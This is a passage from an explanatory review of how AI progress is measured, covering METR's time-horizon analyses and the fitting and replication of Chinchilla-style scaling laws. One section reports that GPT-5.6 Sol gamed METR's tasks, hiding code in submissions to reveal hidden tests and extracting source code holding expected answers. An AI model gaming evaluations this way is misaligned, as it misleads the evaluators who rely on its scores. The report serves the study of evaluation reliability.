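where λ is the amount of extra noise, measured in multiples of the noise already present, and k is the strength of the effect. Setting λ to −1 takes away the original noise and gives a corrected horizon of e^(−k) times the observed one. For Opus 4.6 the correction is −36%, which means that doubling the noise raises its horizon by a bit more than half on average.

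This is itself an extrapolation from datasets with more noise to a hypothetical one with no noise. In the simulations that roughly doubled the noise, the horizon increased by between 0% and 150%. Barry can't rule out a true correction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

The next table shows what the various choices do to Opus 4.6. Values marked "about" follow from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

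| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Noise correction, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Noise correction, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The noise correction hardly changes the shared-slope estimate, but it brings the estimates from the different curves much closer together. On the full suite, Barry's corrected estimates all lie between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Some of the disagreement between curves therefore seems to come from how errors in the human times affect each one.

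All these changes lower the 50% horizon, but at least one defensible change would raise it. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up on a task after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, took such failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. For the newest models, that would cancel most of the noise correction.

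ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals widened by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. (AI wrote practically all the code for this analysis, which is public.)

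Errors that grow with task length are more dangerous because they change the slope of the trend line. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the measured doubling time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. In METR's own limitations note, a colleague, Tom Cunningham, similarly warns that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

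### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, METR's estimate would still depend on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount. One critic of the original chart argued that this relationship looked convincing only for tasks of under a minute. A reader then refitted the line without the SWAA tasks. The average success rate still fell by between 7 and 8 percentage points per doubling, almost the same as before, but the line explained only 51% of the variation, down from 83%. Human time therefore still predicts difficulty on the longer tasks, but much less closely.

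Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption more carefully. They used the shared-slope version as their baseline because it had done best in Barry's comparison, and built two alternatives.

The simpler one, Model 1, replaces ln t with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline can never decrease, so longer tasks can't become easier on average. All 26 AIs share it, so data from every AI helps determine its shape. Barry had also tried splines, but with a separate one for each AI, and they did no better than the simpler curve.

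Model 2 uses item response theory. It gives every task its own hidden difficulty, which follows the spline on average but can differ from it because of the task's family or the task itself. Repeated runs on one task tend to agree, so the model doesn't treat them as fully independent evidence.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian scored predictions on task families that they had left out of the fit. Two of their four measures, the log score and the Brier score, assess the predicted success rates as a whole. The log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the Brier score averages squared errors. The other two measures assess only the placement of the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated each measure with three weightings: equal weight for all tasks, equal weight for all families, and METR's square-root compromise.

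Both new models did better than the baseline on all 12 scores, but the scores all use the same attempts, so they aren't independent. The improvement comes mainly from the middle of the range, which is where the fitted spline differs most from a straight line. For most individual AIs, the uncertainty is too large to say which model is better.

The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is on average barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes.

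Where difficulty barely changes with task length, the time horizon is extremely sensitive to small changes in ability. Suppose that all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally difficult. A model slightly too weak for that difficulty would have a horizon just under 2 minutes, and a slightly better one would have a horizon just over 30. METR's chart would show this tiny gain in ability as almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at METR's long-run pace. Difficulty isn't actually constant over this range, so the effect is less dramatic, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and have the same height on the chart.

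The corrected chart looks very different from METR's in the 2-to-30-minute band. But Model 2 also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted these abilities on METR's chart, only shifting and stretching the scale to fit, the two sets of points were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). A high R² is easy to get when both series rise steeply over the years. Stronger evidence is that the abilities match METR's horizons visibly better than Model 2's own horizons do.

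This happens because, with a shared slope, METR's formula makes a model's ability a multiple of ln h, so a horizon is an ability score expressed in minutes. METR estimates that score from performance on all the tasks, so one flat stretch has little effect on it and distorts only the conversion into minutes. The critic of the original chart had already found something similar. By assuming a slope of 0.7 for every model, he could recover the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, without knowing which tasks it had solved. He took this as a sign that the horizon adds little to an ordinary benchmark score. It also suggests that the trend doesn't depend on the details of the curve.

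A reader of METR's chart therefore has to choose between two interpretations. If the chart shows ability in the logistic sense, equal multiples are roughly equal steps in ability, but the labels in minutes are unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian say the quantity shouldn't be called a time horizon. If the chart shows true time horizons, the labels are right, but equal multiples no longer represent equal gains.

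The growth is still exponential, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. For the strongest models, their curves and the baseline nearly coincide. The flat stretch mainly affects the GPT-4 era, when the leading models had horizons of a few minutes.

### How to score a model that cheats

Every analysis so far has taken the passes and fails as given, but scoring was the problem in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The model had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

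METR calculated the 50% horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, that gap equals more than two and a half years of progress. By comparison, Barry's alternative curves moved recent 50% horizons by at most 35%.

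Counting cheating as failure is fair if the question is whether the model did the task as instructed, but it underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids treating the model as unable to solve those tasks, but it assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of software skill.

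A bootstrap can't show which of these rules to use, because it resamples attempts that have already been scored. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't include the other two estimates.

METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. That judgement is sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, GPT-5.6 Sol can't also serve as independent evidence for the trend.

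METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the setup around a model can affect how often it cheats. Two laboratories could therefore get different horizons for the same model, even if they used the same tasks and applied the same rule.

### Too few tasks where they matter

Barry concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. The bootstrap intervals reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite, and they often span a factor of two in each direction. The results of most of his alternative analyses fall inside these intervals.

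Critics have pointed out that the suite has very few tasks of certain lengths. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between 1 and 4 hours, the range that the leading models' horizons passed through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The critic who noted this attributed it to the model failing all six tasks that took two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and he suspected that Anthropic had deliberately held back on that skill.

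He also worried that companies could raise their models' time horizons, intentionally or not, by training on the kinds of tasks listed in HCAST's public descriptions. Barry's test on private tasks would expose a model that had learned the published solutions, but not one trained on thousands of similar problems, because that training would improve its performance on the private tasks too.

By 2026 the shortage was in longer tasks. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* illustrates the resulting problem with Opus 4.6, which passed 98% of its attempts on the 82 tasks of under four minutes. The critics think these tasks add almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls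 to 50%.

In a logistic fit, easy tasks add little information about the curve's position. The information from an attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so an attempt at 98% adds about a thirteenth as much as one at 50%. It would be better if easy tasks had no effect on the estimate, but Barry's experiment with the edited results showed that they do. The few failures among them affect the slope, which determines how far to the right the curve crosses 50%.

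A METR employee who answered the post in its comments conceded the main point. He agreed that Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon was beyond what the suite could accurately measure. He disputed that the intervals were as bad as they looked, since much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks and affects all models together, so that differences between models are generally significant. (The critics had also complained that METR didn't test models in the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. They withdrew this after readers pointed out that METR had done so and found no significant difference.)

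METR and its critics mostly describe the same weakness, which is that there are too few long tasks to show which curve is right. The alternative curves give similar horizons for older models, for which tasks are plentiful, but they diverge for Opus 4.6. The private-task test supports METR's ranking, since leaving out 34 tasks changed Opus 4.6's estimated horizon more than any reasonable change of curve did. GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception, because a scoring decision affected its estimate more than anything else did.

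METR's intervals are also too narrow as a guide to real work. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained and automatically scored, so no resample will contain a month-long project with colleagues and changing requirements.

Building longer tasks is slow. According to an estimate in one reply to the critics, the human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. METR also worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but models had apparently solved part of it before it was finished, and its tasks were less representative of the existing suite.

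METR's next attempt, published in November 2026, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task that required judgement, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

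Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models, but difficulty may not keep the same relationship to human time on those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should keep rising with the logarithm of human time beyond the present 30 hours. If the relationship flattened between, for example, 40 and 200 hours, horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability. If it steepened, horizons would almost stop growing even as models kept improving.

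## Designing and fitting a scaling law

Researchers who fit a scaling law train their own models, so they can choose each model's size and how much text to train it on. This gives them much cleaner data than METR and Epoch AI, which have to work with whatever models companies release. But the researchers have to make those choices before they see the results, and a poor choice can bias the forecast even if every measurement is perfect.

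### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and described their loss with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The other five values come from the fit:

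- E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.

The exponents determine how quickly the last two terms shrink. The published values are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21% and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18%.

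Training takes roughly C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). With a fixed budget C, a larger model therefore gets fewer tokens. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the lowest point of this curve, its slope with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In other words, at the best split, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

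N* = G × (C/6)^a and D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

With the published exponents, a is 0.45 and b is 0.55. With ten times the computing power, the optimal model has 2.8 times the parameters and trains on 3.5 times the tokens. Tokens grow faster because the data term shrinks more slowly. On logarithmic axes, N* and D* are straight lines with slopes a and b, and G sets their intercepts. An accurate forecast requires the correct slope and intercept.

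This was a big change from the earlier scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), which recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the earlier study's use of the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the size of training steps over time) for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

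As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computing power as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

### Two ways to fit it

What Hoffmann and colleagues call Approach 2 doesn't estimate the whole formula, only the best split. It has three steps:

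1. Choose several computing budgets. For each one, train models of different sizes, and give the smaller models more tokens so that every run costs the same.
2. Plot the loss against the logarithm of N. The points form a U, because the models on the left are too small and those on the right see too few tokens. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as N*.
3. Plot these lowest points against the budgets on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Its slope is a.

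The U-shaped curves are called IsoFLOP curves. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted nine of them, with budgets from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, and got a = 0.49. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses the same method for Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta's largest experimental budget was 10^22 FLOP, and its researchers extended the line to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times that budget. The extrapolation gave a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. To forecast benchmark results, they also had to fit a second, S-shaped curve that converts the model's predicted likelihoods into accuracy.

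Approach 3 fits E, A, B, α and β to all the runs at once. Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad runs don't dominate the fit. No formula gives the best values directly, so an algorithm has to search for them from many starting points.

Approach 3 gave a = 0.46, which looks close to 0.49 and to the 0.50 from Approach 1, a method that uses whole training curves. But at Gopher's budget, Approach 3 recommends 40 billion parameters and Approach 1 recommends 67 billion. The Chinchilla test doesn't settle which is right, because it compared a 70-billion-parameter model only with a much larger one. (A later replication found the published Approach 3 estimates inconsistent with the other two methods.)

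### How perfect data can give a wrong answer

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the parabola method on simulated experiments without noise. They calculated losses from the loss formula, with the published Chinchilla exponents, at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they used 15 model sizes, from 1/16 to 16 times the true optimum.

Approach 2 got the exponent for tokens right to six decimal places, but its intercept was wrong, so it recommends 5.1% too few tokens at every budget. The base-10 logarithm of the intercept came out as −0.578 instead of −0.555. That 4.1% error means little because the zero of a logarithm depends on the units, whereas the 5.1% error in tokens is the same in any units.

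The cause is that an IsoFLOP curve isn't really a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N*, so that w = 0 at the true optimum. Along an IsoFLOP curve, the formula becomes

L = E + P × (e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β)

where P is the value of αA/N^α at the optimum. Near w = 0, this is approximately

L ≈ constant + P × [(α + β)/2 × w² − (α² − β²)/6 × w³]

The w² term is a parabola with its minimum in the right place, but the w³ term makes one side of the curve steeper than the other. If α is larger than β, the left side is steeper, and a symmetric parabola fits best with its minimum slightly too far to the right. The method therefore picks a model that is too large and trains it on too few tokens.

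The budget affects only P, which stretches the curve vertically without moving the parabola's lowest point. The percentage error is therefore the same at every budget, so the slope of the final line stays correct.

For 15 evenly spaced sizes from 1/k to k times the optimum, the least-squares fit shifts w by about 0.11 × (α − β) × (ln k)². This calculated shift closely matches the simulated errors in Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the same study. The second column of results is for a much more lopsided surface, with α three times β.

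| Sampled sizes, relative to the optimum | Token error, Chinchilla exponents | Token error, α = 3β |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| 1/8 to 8 | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 | −5.1% | −23.1% |

### Centring the sampled sizes

The simulated experiments so far had an unrealistic advantage because the sampled model sizes were centred exactly on the optimum. Real researchers run the experiment to find the optimum, so they have to guess where to centre the sizes.

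To isolate the effect of a bad guess at where the valley's lowest point lies, Open Athena used a symmetric surface with α = β = 0.31, which makes the true exponent for tokens 0.5. The w³ term is zero on this surface, so perfectly centred sampling gives no error. The valley's sides still rise faster than a parabola's, so when most of the sampled points lie on one side, the fitted lowest point moves towards them.

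Suppose researchers centre every grid on three times the optimal number of tokens and sample from an eighth to eight times that centre. Each parabola then overestimates the optimum by 2.65%. On logarithmic axes, this raises every point by the same amount, so the line shifts up but keeps its slope.

Suppose the centre is correct at 10^17 FLOP and drifts steadily to three times the optimum at 10^21. The errors at the five budgets are about 0%, −0.3%, −0.2%, +0.6% and +2.6%. These errors tilt the line, raising the fitted exponent from 0.5 to 0.5027. The next table extends both lines beyond the data. Open Athena reports the values at 10^24, and the others follow from the same two fits.

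| Budget (FLOP) | True optimum (billion tokens) | Constant offset | Drifting offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 40.8 | 41.9 (+2.65%) | 41.8 (+2.4%) |
| 10^24 | 408 | 419 (+2.65%) | 423 (+3.7%) |
| 10^25 | 1,291 | 1,325 (+2.65%) | 1,347 (+4.3%) |

At 10^22 the drifting design is slightly more accurate than the constant one, but its error grows with each further power of ten. These errors are small because the surface is symmetric. With α = 3β, the same drift leads to 23% too many tokens at 10^24, or 35% with the narrowest grid.

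No grid width is ideal, because widening the grid increases the error from asymmetry and narrowing it increases the error from bad centring. With Chinchilla's exponents, the widest grid and a constant threefold offset, the total error is only 0.24%, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

### The cost on Llama 3

Czech and colleagues found visible signs of off-centre sampling in the published IsoFLOP curves of Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, and the amount seemed to change with the compute budget. To estimate the effect, they recovered the individual data points from a chart in the Llama 3 paper. Fitting these points with Approach 2 gave a token exponent of 0.5368, which rounds to Meta's published 0.537, so the recovered points seem accurate.

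Czech and colleagues then fitted Approach 3 to the same points and extended both fits to Llama 3's budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The Approach 2 fit gave a token count about 60% higher than the Approach 3 fit. If the Approach 3 surface is right, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the budget, because a run with the best split between parameters and tokens would reach the same loss with 6.5% less compute. They estimated the cost of this waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

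(The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure, which assumes $2 an hour for Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. It implies that the whole run cost about $21 million. That seems to use the chips' peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and at the 16-bit peak the cost would be about twice as high.)

A 60% error in the number of training tokens wastes little compute because, at a fixed budget, loss changes slowly near the optimum. Training on r times the optimal number of tokens wastes roughly (α + β)/2 × (ln r)² of the compute budget. With Chinchilla's exponents and r = 1.6, that is just under 7%. The choice of fitting method therefore has little effect on forecasts of loss but a large effect on forecasts of when developers will run out of text.

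The 60% is a difference between two fits. Nobody has trained the model that Approach 3 recommends to see if it would be better.

Some indirect evidence suggests that badly placed samples caused most of the disagreement between Approach 2 and Approach 3 on the Llama 3 data. Czech and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing points too far to one side of a valley, along with whole budgets whose points didn't form a clear valley. The two approaches then nearly agreed, and the waste almost disappeared. The same filtering helped less with the original Chinchilla data, where the estimated waste at Gopher's budget fell from 37.9% to 12.5%.

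These biases do little harm when a surface's exponents are nearly equal. The w³ term almost vanishes, leaving only the error from bad centring. The waste depends on the square of that error, so a small error wastes almost nothing. In a simulation with Llama 3's fitted exponents (β/α = 0.97), a narrow grid and a threefold drift, Approach 2 wasted 0.2% of the budget, or $39,000. Under the same conditions, it wasted 8.0% for SODA, a model of audio and text with β/α = 1.56, and 10.1% for Sparse-NMM, a multimodal model with β/α = 1.91.

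A simple drift therefore can't explain the 6.5% on the real Llama 3 data. Czech and colleagues conclude that the actual sampling problems were worse than the simulated ones, and concede that such irregular problems are hard to quantify.

### Whether fitting all five values is better

Czech and colleagues recommend Approach 3 or a variant of it. However, their noise-free tests favour it by construction, because the simulated losses come from the Chinchilla formula, the same one Approach 3 fits. They acknowledge that they assume this formula is correct. Approach 2 assumes less about the shape of the loss surface, and the real surface may not follow the Chinchilla formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, proposes a formula whose IsoFLOP curves look like Chinchilla's near the optimum but level off at both ends.

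Approach 3 also has a reputation for being unstable. Near the best fit, changes in A and B hardly affect the error, while changes in α and β affect it strongly. In one of the noise-free examples, the error surface was about 3.5×10^11 times as curved in its most curved direction as in its least. A search algorithm can easily stop before it has found the best values of A and B. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) similarly reports that fitting the formula separately for each optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) was numerically unstable and gave highly correlated fitted values.

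To address this, Czech and colleagues propose searching only over α and β. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three exactly. In the same example, this reduced the ratio from 3.5×10^11 to about 11.

They compared the methods on noisy simulated data, with 9,216 fits for each. These were the worst errors in the exponent a:

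| Method | Worst error |
|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 716% |
| Approach 3, one random starting point | 296% |
| Approach 3, as Hoffmann and colleagues specified it | 44% |
| Search over α and β only | 34% |

The test conditions were unfavourable to Approach 2 because they combined α = 3β with a threefold drift. But even on a symmetric surface with perfect centring, where Approach 2 has no bias, the variance of its estimates was about eight times that of the other methods.

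The 296% and 44% rows are both "Approach 3", so a paper that names only the approach doesn't give readers enough information to repeat the fit. The details also made a large difference between versions of the study itself. In the February web version, the best form of Approach 3 missed α by up to 5% on noise-free data. In the March paper, the typical error of a comparable setup was around 0.00001%.

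### Varying the tokens per parameter

Even the best algorithm can't recover information that the experiment didn't collect. Many developers train at about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work, and some researchers fit scaling laws to models that all share one such ratio. If D = kN for every model and the exponents are equal, the formula reduces to

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

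If the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β is fitted to models that all have the same ratio k of training tokens (D) to parameters (N), and α = β, then the loss is E + (A + B/k^β)/N^α. The data then determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. With α = β = 0.31 and k = 20, the sum is 558 both for A = 400 and B = 400 and for A = 200 and B = 906, so both pairs predict the same loss for every model in the experiment. But the first pair implies that the best ratio for a given compute budget is 1 token per parameter, and the second implies about 130.

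Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, so in principle such data can separate A from B. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the difficulty, by the usual numerical measure, grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap makes A and B about four times as hard to separate.

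They also tested two sampling designs on small models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, which form a narrow fan of rays on a chart of dataset size (D) against model size (N). The other was a grid that combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens. They trained models on five collections of text, fitted four scaling laws, and predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

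| | Fan of rays | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| R² on the fitted models | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| R² on held-out models | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Typical error on held-out models (root mean square) | 0.237 | 0.156 |

The fan fitted its own data better than the grid did but predicted new models less accurately, so a close fit to the training runs is a poor reason to trust a scaling law. The grid's predictions were more accurate in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Those comparisons reused the same trained models with different random starts for the fit, so they weren't 1,500 separate experiments, but the grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage.

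The grid's advantage may come mostly from its wider range of ratios, which ran from about 0.2 to 55 tokens per parameter. That would still support the paper's advice to vary the ratio widely. Kricheli and colleagues suggest, for example, splitting 20 runs evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. An IsoFLOP experiment already varies the ratio within each budget, and the original Chinchilla data easily pass their test for sufficient variety. Researchers can therefore run an IsoFLOP experiment and fit the results with Approach 3.

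It is less clear how much this matters for large models. When Kricheli and colleagues compared equal-sized subsets of ten public collections of training results, the grid-like subsets did better in only about half of the comparisons. None of the subsets consisted of a single ray, so the worst case remains untested at that scale. In a small preliminary experiment with ratios between 10 and 15, which are closer to those developers use, the grid did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance.

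## Re-running published scaling laws

The published Approach 3 fit of the Chinchilla formula did not match the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to reproduce that fit from a chart in the original paper that shows each trained model as a coloured dot.

A dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the loss. The researchers converted the paper's PDF into a vector format that stores the coordinates and colour of every dot, then used the axis labels and colour bar to work out each model's size, compute and loss. The bar has 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01.

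This gave Besiroglu and colleagues 245 of the original 400 or more models. Five of these had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets. They left those five out and fitted the formula to the other 240.

| | Published fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
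| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The important change is in β. B is five times larger, but its standard error is very large because a higher B can mostly offset a higher β.

Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter and the refit about 20, though the exact ratio depends on the compute budget. At the budget DeepMind used for Chinchilla, the published values give a model with 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, while the refit gives 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. The refit is close to the real Chinchilla (70 billion and 1.4 trillion) and agrees with the other two approaches, so the formula did not cause the conflict.

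### Rounding and an early stop

One of the published fit's two faults was rounding. The paper's text gives β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found a more precise value, 0.2849, in comments that DeepMind had left in the paper's source file. Because β is an exponent on a very large number, this small difference makes the data term 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss.

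The other fault was in the search for the best values. DeepMind's algorithm adjusted the five values step by step and was set to stop when further steps brought almost no improvement. But the code averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up. With 400 runs, averaging made every improvement 400 times smaller, so the algorithm stopped while the fit was still improving. The original researchers confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

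The next table separates the two faults. The log-likelihood measures how well each version fits the 240 recovered points (higher is better). The last column gives the best split, calculated by formula from each set of values.

| Version | Log-likelihood | Tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 562 | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 838 | 59 |
| Refit | 880 | 18 |

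Rounding caused most of the poor fit, but the early stop caused most of the bad recommendation. Restoring the missing digits would have made the problem look nearly solved on a chart of the errors, even though the formula still gave three times too many tokens per parameter.

The early stop also explains why DeepMind reported so little uncertainty. In the original bootstrap, the algorithm stopped early on every resample, before the values had moved far from where they started, so all the resamples gave almost the same answer. DeepMind's interval for a ran from 0.454 to 0.455, while Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching DeepMind's interval would take 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 in their fit, or 600,000, and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. (Their paper misprints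 the multiplication as 240 × 2,116, which comes to about 508,000.)

A reader could have caught this without the data by comparing the width of the interval with the number of training runs.

The replication covers only part of the original data, and nobody knows whether the missing runs resemble the others. As a check, Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five outliers and reported that a stays at 0.51, but the exponents they print for that fit (0.345 and 0.452) give 0.57. Even the main refit is imprecise at larger scales. For a budget of 10^26 FLOP, it is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which means a model of between 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

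### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The replication made Chinchilla's three approaches agree, but it didn't explain why Kaplan and colleagues had reached a very different answer in 2020. Their first fit had an exponent a of 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 after estimating how much compute they would have saved by using smaller batches (a batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment). At Chinchilla's compute budget, the first fit gives an optimal model size of 3.8 trillion parameters and the adjusted fit gives about 820 billion, while Chinchilla has 70 billion.

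Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their result differed from Kaplan's. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one choice at a time. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two web-text datasets.

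| Training and counting choices | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer out of their compute count. This layer turns the model's internal state into a prediction for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. It accounts for about 10% of the computation in the largest of Porian's models but about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out greatly understates the compute that small models use.

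The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, which can be more than a small model with a small budget should see in its whole training run. Such models needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up, so the best small models appeared to need a lot of text, and the number of tokens seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warm-up of one token per parameter.

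The batches were also too large for small models. With about half a million tokens per batch, the best small models received only a few hundred parameter updates.

Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, had little effect on how the best model size grows with compute. Adding it moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 without any decay. Decay does lower a model's loss, and by more at larger compute budgets.

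The three real causes all harm the smallest models most and have less effect as models grow, so they tilt the fitted line instead of just shifting it. Drifting sample sizes also tilted the line in the simulations by Czech and colleagues.

Porian and colleagues tuned batch size and learning rate on small models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla recommends, so the tuning could have favoured that ratio. They think this is unlikely, partly because the same settings worked on the other dataset, which they had not used for tuning. Their largest models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

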